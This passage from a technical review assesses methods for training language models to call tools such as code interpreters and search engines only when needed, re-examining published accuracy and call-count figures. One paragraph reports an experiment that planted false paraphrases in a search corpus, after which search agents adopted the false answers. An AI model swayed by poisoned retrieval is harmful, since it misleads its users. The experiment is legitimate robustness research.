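The remaining model, ZeroTIR, comes from *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which also started from pretrained models and rewarded only outcomes. It often settled at between one and two calls per response. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it just once, even though the training allowed more. The researchers think that early attempts with several calls received little reward because the code was poor. So an outcome-only reward doesn't always keep increasing the number of calls.

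Zeng and colleagues tracked interpreter calls during training to get more direct evidence. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the ReTool recipe and DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. The reward did not depend on the number of calls, and each attempt could make up to 16. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per question to 6.8, and the smallest model's calls rose especially fast. *ToRL* (2025) reports a similar early trend in another mathematics model, where the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps.

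To judge whether the models called the interpreter too often after reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues estimated a ceiling from the fine-tuned models before that training. For each question, they took the largest number of calls these earlier models needed to reach a correct answer in 1,024 attempts, then averaged over questions. All three trained models exceeded this ceiling. But a ceiling taken from a weaker model may not suit a stronger one, which could be solving new problems by running more code.

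The rise from 2.2 to 6.8 calls was also on AIME problems, where the 7B model had been weak, so it doesn't show that the model was calling the interpreter on questions it could already answer. The next table shows accuracy with the interpreter, with average calls in brackets, before and after training with each of two rewards. The "charged" rows come from an experiment described below.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
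|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome-only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, charged per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, before training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome-only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, charged per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

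Most of the extra calls went to problems that the models had been failing. At 32B, calls on GSM8K halved while calls on AIME more than doubled, which is roughly what a model should do as it learns where it needs help. But this is only a difference between benchmarks, and the model could have learned to call the interpreter more often when a problem looks like a competition problem.

The calls also had benefits that a call count does not measure. In the original ReTool run, the share of AIME responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 40.9% to 67.0%. Responses became about 40% shorter because code replaced long written calculations.

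Calls may persist on easy questions partly because DAPO discards any group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. A question that the model always gets right, with or without a call, therefore has no direct effect on its calling, and its behaviour on such questions depends on habits it acquires on harder ones. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to use a calculator on arithmetic puzzles and found that this rule removed 60.7% of groups.

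### A charge of 0.05 per call

To test the effect of not penalizing calls, Zeng and colleagues continued training the models they had already trained on outcome alone. A correct answer still earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each call, up to 16 calls. They also used groups of 32 attempts, so that more groups would include a correct answer with few calls.

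Answering directly with success rate *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Using *k* calls with success rate *q* is worth

*q*(1 − 0.05*k*) − (1 − *q*) = *q*(2 − 0.05*k*) − 1

So the calls pay only if

*q* / *p* > 2 / (2 − 0.05*k*)

For one call, the right-hand side is 2/1.95, or about 1.026, so the call must raise the success rate by about 2.6% of its current value. If the model succeeds 20% of the time alone, it needs to reach only 20.5% with the call. If it succeeds 95% of the time, it needs to reach 97.4%. Above 97.5%, no call can be worthwhile, because *q* can't exceed 1. Five calls must multiply the success rate by 1.14, and 16 calls by 1.67.

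Unlike a fixed penalty per call, this penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers. Calls are therefore rarely penalized on problems that the model almost always fails, so the penalty deters neither useful attempts with code nor wasted calls on those problems.

The penalty of 0.05 per call can affect training more than its size implies. Suppose all 32 attempts at a question are correct, half with one call and half with two. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.90. The usual scaling within the group turns these into +1 and −1, the same values that right and wrong answers would get in an evenly split group. But DAPO normally discards groups in which every answer is correct, so this effect occurs only if that rule is relaxed.

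With the penalty, average calls over the three tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7 at 7B and from 2.8 to 1.1 at 32B. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average at 7B and rose by less than a point at 32B. The 7B loss came from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by about four points. That test has 30 problems, with eight attempts each, so the drop could easily be chance. At both sizes, calls fell by a larger share on GSM8K than on AIME, which is expected if the penalty removes the least useful calls first.

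The larger groups probably weren't responsible. In separate runs, Zeng and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 along with the sampling temperature, and the average number of calls stayed between 4.7 and 5.1.

Some developers reward tool calls instead. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a bonus of 0.1 to correct answers that use tools, plus 0.01 that scales with the number of calls. Its model averaged 62.6% on AIME with 6.3 calls. Doubling the 0.01 part raised calls slightly, to 6.6, and accuracy was slightly lower at 61.8%.

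### Preference training on solutions with few calls

Zeng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They ran the models 1,024 times on GSM8K training questions and paired solutions that used at most one tool call with solutions that used many.

ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer tool calls on average and Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer, while their accuracy rose by about 3% and 1% respectively. On GSM8K, ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. On AIME 2025 its calls fell only from 3.1 to 2.5, so the training didn't suppress calls uniformly. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, although it rose on the other two tests.

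Zeng and colleagues describe this as aligning the model's view of its knowledge with its real knowledge. The pairs don't show that, because they differ in the number of tool calls. A model could satisfy them by making fewer calls on anything that looks like a GSM8K problem, without any change in what it knows about itself.

### A distorted self-estimate or free calls

Zeng and colleagues inferred the "epistemic illusion" from models' behaviour. They never asked a model for its chance of success or read an estimate from its internal activity. The number of calls on AIME could have grown simply because calls carried no penalty, since accuracy also rose a great deal there. That would also explain why a small penalty removed so many calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

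The lack of a penalty for tool calls doesn't explain calls that lower accuracy, because even a reward based only on outcomes discourages those. ReTool-32B's reconstructed accuracy on GSM8K was 94.9% alone and 88.8% with the interpreter available, and preference training that reduced its calls recovered much of the loss. A model with sound estimates of *p* and *q* that maximised its reward on these questions wouldn't lose six points. ReTool-32B may underestimate its own accuracy or overestimate the interpreter's usefulness, but it may also be carrying over a habit from the competition-style problems it trained on.

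Training may also change *p*. The reconstructed unaided accuracy on GSM8K is 91.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85.8% for ReTool-7B, which Zeng and colleagues trained from it. If training with the interpreter weakened the model's unaided arithmetic, some of the added calls were a correct response to a lower success rate. But ReTool-7B may score lower because working without the interpreter is unlike its training, in which case 85.8% understates its ability.

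Zeng and colleagues tested only mathematics with Python, and they acknowledge that search engines and other tools may behave differently. Some evidence suggests similar behaviour in image models. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), three models trained with reinforcement learning zoomed in on part of the image for more than 94% of questions, though zooming raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points on either of two tests and sometimes lowered it. During training, one of them, DeepEyes, also became more accurate without the zoom tool. It could often answer correctly while ignoring the enlarged image, so rewarding correct answers did not discourage zooming.

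After training, a model might call the interpreter more often because it misjudges its own reliability or because the reward doesn't penalize calls. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the model, before and after training, to estimate its chance of success with and without the interpreter on questions where they had measured both rates. If calls rose while the estimates stayed accurate, the reward would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also keep the interpreter listed in the prompt but block its use, which would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the calls and how much from the listing alone.

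## Training models to make fewer calls

The penalty of 0.05 per call removed most interpreter calls in mathematics, although it gave the model no direct information about which questions it could answer alone. Other methods try to supply that information from the model's own predictions, a stronger model's labels, or a comparison between attempts at the same question. If the source is poor, the model can learn to call less on the questions where it most needs help.

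### Toolformer

An early method measured the benefit of each call on the model itself. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model with 6.7 billion parameters write possible calls into ordinary web text, to a calculator, a Wikipedia search and three other tools. They ran each call and measured the model's loss on the words that followed, which is high when the model finds those words hard to predict. Let *L*⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let *L*⁻ be the loss without the result, taking whichever is lower of making no call and making a call that returns nothing. They kept the call only if

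*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls.

Like the rule *q* − *p* > *c*/*V*, the filter keeps a call only if its gain exceeds a threshold. If the model can already predict the result of a sum, the calculator adds nothing and the filter drops the call. But a call that makes existing text easier to predict doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to answer correctly. The filter also ran before the fine-tuning, so it couldn't account for later changes in the model's knowledge.

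Schick and colleagues wanted more calls than the trained model made by default, so during testing they let it start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens. A setting like this changes the number of calls without changing what the model has learned.

### SMART: labels from a stronger model

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training on worked solutions that mix steps done from the model's own knowledge with steps that use a tool. Its roughly 5,000 training questions cover three domains. The mathematics questions combine simple arithmetic with hard computation, for which the model can run code. The "time" questions combine stable facts with fast-changing ones, for which it can search. The "intention" questions are vague requests, and the model has to ask the user for missing details. GPT-4o split each question into steps,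 labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and justified each label. The share of steps that needed a tool was 13% in mathematics, 20% in time and 45% in intention.

Qian and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on these solutions. All five were trained on the same GPT-4o labels, so they learned which steps are generally hard rather than what each model could do.

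They report 24% less tool use than the untrained models given the same tools, and 37% better performance than the best baseline. The results vary widely by domain. Recalculated from their results, the number of calls fell by about 65% in mathematics and 40% in time but rose by about 33% in intention, where the untrained models had often asked the user too little. The performance figure averages five measures, three of them from the intention domain. Accuracy rose by about 7% in mathematics and 16% in time, relative to its previous value, but the 24-billion-parameter model lost six points in mathematics.

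A general reluctance to call tools can't explain more calls in one domain and fewer in the others. The evidence against such a reluctance is weaker within a single domain. Qian and colleagues define the overuse rate as the share of all questions on which the model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. The table compares the untrained models, given tools, with the same models after training.

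| Model and test | Calls per question | Accuracy | Overuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 2.53 → 0.76 | 83.2% → 83.4% | 66.2% → 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 3.56 → 0.45 | 55.3% → 59.0% | 30.3% → 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics domain | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 35.6% → 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics domain | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 12.5% → 7.8% |

In the third row, the number of calls fell by more than half, but the overuse rate hardly changed. Llama must have made fewer repeat calls within a question, or called less often on questions it couldn't answer alone. The latter could be underuse.

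The choice of training questions may explain some of the remaining overuse. Qian and colleagues discarded every question whose steps all used tools or all did without them, so every training solution contained at least one call. A model could learn from this to make about one call per question. In the time domain, where each question needs a search, all five models averaged between 1.00 and 1.05 calls. On GSM8K, Llama still averaged 0.76 calls per question, though it scored 82.3% without tools.

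Qian and colleagues also tested whether the trained models were more confident in their good choices. They retrained two of the models to begin each step with a marker for reasoning, searching or asking the user, then examined the probabilities of the chosen markers at 50 decision steps. The models gave higher probabilities to choices that matched the reference labels than to choices that didn't, which suggests that the probabilities can partly separate good choices from bad ones. But a choice counted as good if it agreed with GPT-4o, whether or not the model could have done the step alone. The test also didn't compare the models with their versions before training, so it can't show that training improved their confidence.

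### OTC-PO: a reward that shrinks with each call

The first two authors of the threshold theory described earlier also developed a reward method, OTC-PO. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises. In one version the factor for *m* calls is

cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*))

where *c* here is a constant that sets how fast the factor falls, not the cost of a call. If *c* is 4, the factor is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one and 0.71 for two. One call then pays only if 0.87*q* > *p*, so a model that is right more than 87% of the time should never call. Wrong answers earn nothing however many calls they contain, so the model gets no credit for failing cheaply.

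A second version, for GRPO, compares *m* with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far. This partly accounts for the model's ability, but a lucky guess can distort it. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without calls, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight such attempts. After that success, the method treats zero calls as the ideal number for the question, even though the model usually fails without them.

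Wang, Qian and colleagues report that their method, OTC-PO, makes up to 73.1% fewer calls on question-answering benchmarks with comparable accuracy, and raises what they call tool productivity by up to 229.4%. A later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, defines tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. If accuracy were unchanged, a 73.1% cut in calls would raise productivity by 272%. So if both maxima cover the same set of comparisons, accuracy must have fallen by at least 11%, in relative terms, in the comparison with the largest cut in calls. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method, also reports that OTC-PO lost accuracy in an independent rerun.

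### β-GRPO and HiPRAG: judging each search

*Search Wisely* (2025) introduced β-GRPO, which trains search agents by rewarding a correct answer only if the model's confidence in its search queries is at least β. The confidence of a query is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in it. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 4% higher on average than strong baselines across seven question-answering benchmarks.

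β-GRPO assumes that low confidence in a search query is a sign of a bad decision to search. But this confidence is only indirectly related to whether the model can answer without searching. A model can have high confidence in the wording of a query about the capital of France, and β-GRPO would accept that search even though the model could already answer the question. It can also have low confidence in the wording of a query about an obscure composer it needs to look up.

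*HiPRAG* (2025) describes a more direct test. For each search during training, the model also answers the query without the search results, and a judge model compares the two answers. If they agree, the search was unnecessary. For each step without a search, the judge checks whether the model's claim is true, and a false claim counts as a missed search. A correct final answer in the right format then earns a bonus in proportion to

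(necessary searches + correct steps without a search) / (all steps)

The resulting agents averaged 67.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, and 2.3% of their searches were unnecessary by this standard. This method comes closer than the others here to measuring *p* at the moment of each decision, and it penalises underuse as well as overuse. But one unaided answer is a noisy measurement of *p*. If the model is right half the time, the same search counts as unnecessary in about half of attempts.

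### HDPO and Metis

Metis is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answers questions about images and can run code, search the web or search by image. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained it with Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO). They developed HDPO because they think a penalty for tool calls can't work well when it is mixed into the reward for correctness. GRPO divides the rewards in a group of answers by their spread, and when the group has both right and wrong answers, most of that spread comes from correctness. The researchers argue that a small penalty therefore has almost no effect, while a large one also deters calls that the model needs.

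In a group of 16 attempts, eight might be wrong, four correct without a call and four correct with one call. If a correct answer scores 1 and a call subtracts 0.05, the two kinds of correct attempt differ by only 0.10 after scaling, while right and wrong answers differ by about 2. A small penalty can still have a large effect, though. In the mathematics experiments, a penalty of 0.05 removed most of the calls, even though it was part of a mixed reward.

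HDPO gives each attempt two scores. The first is the usual GRPO score for correctness, with a small part for correct formatting. The second rates a correct attempt with *T* calls at 1/(*T* + 1) and compares it only with the other correct attempts in the group. Wrong attempts get zero on the second score, as do all attempts if fewer than two are correct. Training adds the two objectives, giving the second a weight of 0.15. In the group of 16, the two kinds of correct attempt now differ by 0.30, three times as much as before, and adding more wrong answers wouldn't change that difference.

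A call counts as needless if the current model answered the same question correctly without one in other attempts. Attempts that made a call then receive less reward. As the model improves and answers more questions without calls, more calls count as needless.

HDPO does not specify how much a tool call must improve the success rate to be worth making, but its two scores imply a threshold. The following estimate is a rough calculation that Yan and colleagues do not make. Suppose that in a large group of responses to the same question, half call a tool once and half answer directly. If the average success rate is 0.5, the pressures toward accuracy and toward fewer calls balance when the call raises the success rate by about 7.5 percentage points. The threshold is about 10 points at an average of 0.75, and only about 2 at 0.2. The method is therefore lenient toward calls on questions the model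 usually fails even with a tool, and stricter on questions of moderate difficulty.

Yan and colleagues also chose the model's training data based on its measured ability. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on worked examples, leaving out tool demonstrations for any question that the base model got right in all eight attempts without tools. They argue that older demonstrations came from weaker models that needed tools for questions that are easy for a newer model.

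HDPO raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 points on all five benchmarks compared with GRPO trained on correctness alone. Some of these gains are small. The 2.4-point gain on V* Bench, which has 191 questions, amounts to fewer than five more correct answers. Raising the weight of the penalty on calls from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on every benchmark, which is consistent with the penalty deterring useful calls. But the comparison doesn't include call counts, so it doesn't show whether useful calls fell.

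The widely repeated figure for Metis is a fall in redundant tool calls from 98% to 2%. Yan and colleagues describe it as a fall in "tool invocations" in the abstract, in "redundant tool invocations" compared with standard GRPO in the introduction, and in "tool calls" on the project's code page. They don't define "redundant" or name a benchmark for the figure in the text. They say other models' invocation rates are often above 80% or 90%, so the percentages are most likely the share of questions on which a model called any tool, whether or not it needed one.

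Metis scored 65.2% on WeMath, a test of mathematics with images, while its base model scored 38.8%. Yan and colleagues credit the gain to Metis's use of Python. But if Metis called a tool on only 2% of the WeMath questions, those calls could account for at most two of the 26 points. Either the 2% figure comes from another benchmark, or most of the gain came from better reasoning without tools.

### Tool-Light: underuse as a fault

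Most of these methods start from the problem of models overusing tools. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, criticise earlier work for neglecting underuse. Their method, Tool-Light, fine-tunes a model on worked solutions and then applies DPO, the preference training on pairs of answers described earlier.

The training set included only questions that the starting model got wrong without tools. The fine-tuned model then attempted each question several times with tools available. The first round of DPO preferred a correct attempt with few calls to an incorrect one with more. In later rounds, the pairs depended on how often the current model succeeded on each question. On easy questions, training again favoured correct attempts with fewer calls. On hard ones, it favoured the longest correct attempt over the shortest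 incorrect one, to discourage the model from giving up too early.

Unlike a uniform penalty, this makes the direction of training depend on the model's current ability. But questions are split into easy and hard by the model's success with tools, which is closer to *q* than to *p*, so a question that the model can solve only by searching counts as easy once it searches reliably. Also, the preferred attempt on a hard question is the longest one, which may contain more reasoning but no more calls.

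Tool-Light, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged 58.0% across ten mathematics and factual benchmarks. Tool-Star, the best of the other methods, averaged 56.6%. Tool-Light did best with two rounds of the later training, and its average fell to 54.1% after five. When Chen and colleagues chose the preferred attempts at random, its average dropped from 58.0% to 53.6%.

Their measure of underuse, which they call necessity, is flawed because it would give the best possible score to a model that never calls a tool. For each question, a model gains a point for every other method that made more calls and was wrong, and loses a point for every other method that made fewer calls and was right. A model that makes no calls can't lose points, because no method can make fewer than zero.

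### Better selection or fewer calls everywhere

When every call carries the same penalty, a model that can't tell where it needs help makes fewer calls on every question, including the hard ones. The resulting errors on hard questions may not show up in average scores.

Suppose that only 20% of the questions in the worked example are hard, with the same success rates as before. A model that can't tell the questions apart then gains 0.05 on average from calling. Without a penalty for calling, it learns to call every time, and with a penalty of 0.10 per call, it learns never to call. The penalty lowers its overall accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.80, but its accuracy on the hard questions falls from 0.85 to 0.20. If the same training also improved the model's reasoning enough to add a few points, the overall score would look unchanged.

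A falling number of calls at steady accuracy doesn't show that a model has become selective. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that an image model's calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning, and treats this as strong evidence of selectivity. A general drop in willingness to call could produce the same decline.

The usual efficiency measures have the same weakness. The next table gives them for four policies on the mix with 20% hard questions.

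| Policy | Accuracy | Calls per question | Correct answers per call | Overuse rate | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Call on a random fifth | 0.81 | 0.2 | 4.05 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Call on the hard fifth | 0.93 | 0.2 | 4.65 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Never call | 0.80 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Skipping calls at random raises the number of correct answers per call almost fivefold and cuts the overuse rate by four-fifths. Making no calls reduces the overuse rate to zero.

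The last column isolates the quality of the choices. Run the trained model three times on the same questions, once without tools, once with a forced call on every question and once with a free choice. If it chooses to call on a share *r* of the questions, the selection gain is

*A*(free) − [*r* × *A*(forced) + (1 − *r*) × *A*(none)]

where *A* is accuracy. The part in brackets is the score the model would get by calling equally often but at random. A positive result means that its choices contain information about where the tool helps. In the search experiment described at the start, GPT-5.5 had a selection gain of about zero.

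Comparing accuracy before and after training can't replace this test, because training also changes how well the model answers. The published results for Metis don't include a run of the trained model with its tools removed.

Comparing call rates with unaided success rates question by question, as suggested earlier, also shows which calls a model has dropped. If the model has become better at choosing when to call, it makes fewer calls on questions it usually gets right alone and about as many on those where the tool helps most, whereas suppression reduces calls on both kinds of question.

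Some newer methods vary the penalty for tool calls by question. *AdaTIR* adjusts its reward for the question's difficulty, and on AIME 2024 it made 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline while scoring 6.6 points higher, which is two problems out of 30. *R^2* (2026) sorted image questions before training by whether they needed a tool, then penalized any call on those that didn't. Calls fell by 15.38% compared with the untrained model at similar accuracy, a far smaller cut than that claimed for Metis. Labels fixed before training also become outdated when the model learns to answer a question without the tool.

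## Search agents tested with and without search during training

A trainer can track what a model learns during training by switching search off for some attempts at each question and counting how often the model still answers correctly.

Most work of this kind builds on Search-R1, a 2025 recipe for training a model to use a search engine. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) follows Search-R1's standard settings. The model queries a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, receives the three that best match each query, and can search up to four times. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Researchers test such models on single-hop questions, which need one fact, and on multi-hop questions, which chain several, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

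### Searches under an outcome-only reward

In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) first examined how ordinary GRPO training affected Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They took multi-hop questions that the model answered correctly at training step 20 with zero, one or two searches, and checked the same questions at step 240. The model now searched substantially more in all three groups. It still answered some questions correctly, but with extra searches, and it got others wrong. The researchers attribute these errors to misleading search results.

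This comparison probably overstates the change, because attempts selected for being correct with few searches tend to look worse on a second check even if the model hasn't changed. The search count over all training attempts, which avoids this problem, rose from roughly 320 per batch to more than 370 by step 300.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, saw a faster change in their outcome-only run. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. Late in training, about half of all searches came after the model had found enough evidence to answer. They also trained three starting models with GRPO, and all three ended up searching on 100% of the questions they could have answered unaided.

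The same kind of reward can also make a model stop searching too early. Yang and colleagues planted eight paraphrases of a false answer in the Wikipedia copy and left the genuine passage in place. Search-R1 then made 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5, because it tended to stop at the first passage that stated an answer. It switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A model they trained themselves with the exact-match reward adopted the false answer 34% of the time when it had retrieved the genuine passage and 82% when it hadn't. Another search might have helped in most of those failures.

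### The four classes in AKBE

Chen and colleagues call their method AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement). The current model attempts each training question 16 times with search and 8 times without. The prompt for the attempts without search doesn't mention search. AKBE then sorts the question into one of four classes according to which attempts succeeded, and the class determines which attempt, if any, the model is trained to imitate.

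| Class | Attempts with search | Attempts without search | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent | At least one right | All wrong | The right attempt with the fewest searches |
| Efficiency | At least one right | At least one right | A random right attempt without search |
| Hallucination | All wrong | At least one right | A random right attempt without search |
| Both wrong | All wrong | All wrong | None |

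Training then minimises

*L* = *L*(GRPO) + λ*L*(AKBE), where *L*(AKBE) = −Σ log π(*y*\* | *q*)

Here π(*y*\* | *q*) is the probability that the current model assigns to the target text *y*\* for question *q*, and the sum runs over all questions with a target. Lowering this loss makes the target more likely. The GRPO part uses only the 16 attempts with search. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.05, close to one sixteenth, so that a single target doesn't outweigh the 16 attempts.

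One example is a question about which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. With search available, Qwen3-4B wrote that it wasn't immediately familiar with the album and looked it up. With search switched off, it recalled that this was the third album by Die Antwoord. The question falls in the efficiency class, so the attempt without search became the target. This is only one example, but the model was wrong to say the album was unfamiliar, and it said so only when search was available.

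### When one right answer counts as knowing

AKBE treats a question as known if at least one of eight unaided attempts succeeds. If the model's unaided success rate is *p*, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, so a question it gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of counting as known. The target would then be a direct answer even if search raised the success rate to 95%, because AKBE doesn't estimate the difference between the success rates with and without search (*q* − *p* in the decision rule).

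*REIN* (2026), which teaches models when to decline a question, uses the same test and describes the result as an estimate that depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings. With four attempts instead of eight, a question the model gets right on 10% of attempts would count as known 34% of the time.

Chen and colleagues checked how often a question counted as known because of a lucky guess. Early in training, questions that counted as known had an average of 5.0 right answers out of eight, and 18.1% had exactly one. Late in training, the average was 5.2, and 16.7% had exactly one. They conclude that the estimate is reliable and that the small λ limits the harm from lucky guesses. But even late in training, about a third of the "known" questions had three or fewer right answers.

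The check also fails to catch questions that are easy to guess. Their example of a harmful search seems to depend on which of two people lived longer, the artist Arline Burks Gant or the film director Maurice Pialat. The search returned pages about Barbara Stoddard Burks, and the model treated her and Gant as the same person. Without search, the model answered correctly, and it may have known the dates. But guessing at random between the two people would give the right answer at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, and at least four times 64% of the time.

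### Results against rerun baselines

Chen and colleagues reran the rival methods with the same starting models and search engine. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, with searches per question in brackets. Of the methods described earlier, OTC-PO shrinks the reward for a correct answer as calls increase, and β-GRPO requires confident queries.

| Method | Multi-hop | Single-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.40% (3.16) | 54.97% (1.41) |
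| OTC-PO | 41.27% (2.06) | 54.90% (1.02) |
| β-GRPO | 46.39% (3.01) | 55.30% (1.53) |
| AKBE, offline version | 45.84% (2.45) | 55.06% (1.22) |
| AKBE | 46.82% (2.60) | 55.90% (1.16) |

AKBE beat Search-R1 on accuracy while searching about 18% less. The reported gain of 1.85 points is an unweighted average over seven tests, and it is raised by a 4.8-point gain on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, so the gain there is six more right answers. The averages in the table, which give larger tests more weight, show gains of 1.4 points on multi-hop questions and 0.9 on single-hop ones. For every method, Chen and colleagues also picked the checkpoint that scored best on these same tests, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

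OTC-PO's results suggest that training made it search too little. On single-hop questions, it still made about one search and lost almost no accuracy. On multi-hop questions, it made 1.10 fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost 4.13 points, with the biggest loss, six points, on HotpotQA. By the decision rule, the skipped searches were worth making unless saving one search is worth more than about 3.8% of a correct answer. AKBE made only 0.54 more searches than OTC-PO and scored 5.55 points higher. Nobody tested the finished model with search forced on every question, so some of OTC-PO's loss could also come from worse reasoning after training.

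AKBE can produce the same fault. When Chen and colleagues removed the targets for tool-dependent questions, every remaining target was a direct answer, and multi-hop accuracy fell to 43.56% with 2.15 searches, below plain GRPO. They also tried a DPO version that trained the model away from the attempts with the most searches, which did well until about step 150 and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to good and bad attempts sharing most of their searching behaviour, which taught the model to avoid searching in general.

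Search counts from different papers can't be compared directly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Search-R1 made 3.77 searches per multi-hop question in Chen and colleagues' rerun, but between 1.15 and 1.43 on the same four tests in Tang and colleagues' results. Different prompts or starting checkpoints could explain the gap, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

### Does tracking the boundary matter?

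The offline version of AKBE builds the same classes and targets from a single model that has finished GRPO training. It scored 1.0 point below AKBE on multi-hop questions and 0.8 below on single-hop ones. Chen and colleagues think a finished model's boundary overstates what the weaker model can answer without search at the start of training, so the weaker model learns to skip searches it still needs. That fits the multi-hop results, where the offline version made fewer searches, but not the single-hop results, where it made slightly more. The offline targets were also written by another model, which could explain some of the gap in scores.

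Tang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their own method, SAAS, and a 3-billion-parameter model. Fixing the boundary before training lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.8%, but the reason isn't obvious. A boundary measured on the untrained model should mark fewer questions as answerable without search and so lead to more searches, but searches fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.07 per question.

Tang and colleagues provide better evidence that the boundary moves. In an outcome-only run, the share of questions answerable without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Chen and colleagues report a 4.2-point rise in the efficiency class during AKBE training and call it "knowledge internalization". That interpretation is less certain because the hallucination class shrank over the same period, and questions move from that class to the efficiency class when search starts to succeed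 on them, with no change in what the model knows.

### SAAS: paired groups and a staged curriculum

SAAS trains the model by changing the reward, without giving it texts to imitate. The model attempts each question four times without search and four times with it. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the question counts as not needing search. If none of those succeeds but at least one attempt with search does, it counts as needing search. All other questions are undetermined.

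An attempt earns a score for how closely its answer overlaps with the reference answer. If the answer is fully correct, SAAS then subtracts

- 0.05 for every search, when the question needs none;
- 0.05 for every search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used, when it needs search;
- nothing, when the question is undetermined.

The penalty starts only after accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. Before that, the model trains on correctness alone, so that it learns to search effectively before it learns to search less. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed penalty instead of one set question by question, searching dropped sharply and training collapsed around step 250. With the question-by-question penalty but no first stage, the model reached 40.9% accuracy with 0.95 searches, compared with 45.8% and 1.13 for full SAAS.

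They also varied how many times the model must answer a question correctly without search before the question is marked as not needing it. Lowering this number from two to one, the value AKBE uses, cut accuracy from 45.8% to 43.1%. Raising it to three or four cut accuracy about as much. A higher number exempts more questions from the penalty, and there is no obvious reason for that to lower accuracy, so some of these gaps may be noise between training runs.

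The next table compares SAAS with GRPO trained on correctness, averaged over seven tests. The last column shows how often the model searched on questions it could answer alone, which was 100% of the time for all three GRPO models.

| Starting model | GRPO: accuracy (searches) | SAAS: accuracy (searches) | SAAS: answerable questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% (2.26) | 45.8% (1.13) | 60.6% |
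| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% (2.94) | 48.7% (0.97) | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% (2.21) | 52.8% (1.25) | 47.5% |

SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67%, and accuracy fell slightly each time. With the 7B model, most of the loss was on multi-hop questions: accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA but didn't fall on TriviaQA, a single-hop test. OTC-PO showed a stronger form of the same pattern. The HotpotQA searches that SAAS removed had each added about two points of accuracy, so removing them was a mistake only if a search costs less than about 2% of the value of a right answer.

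### KbSD: a teacher with hints

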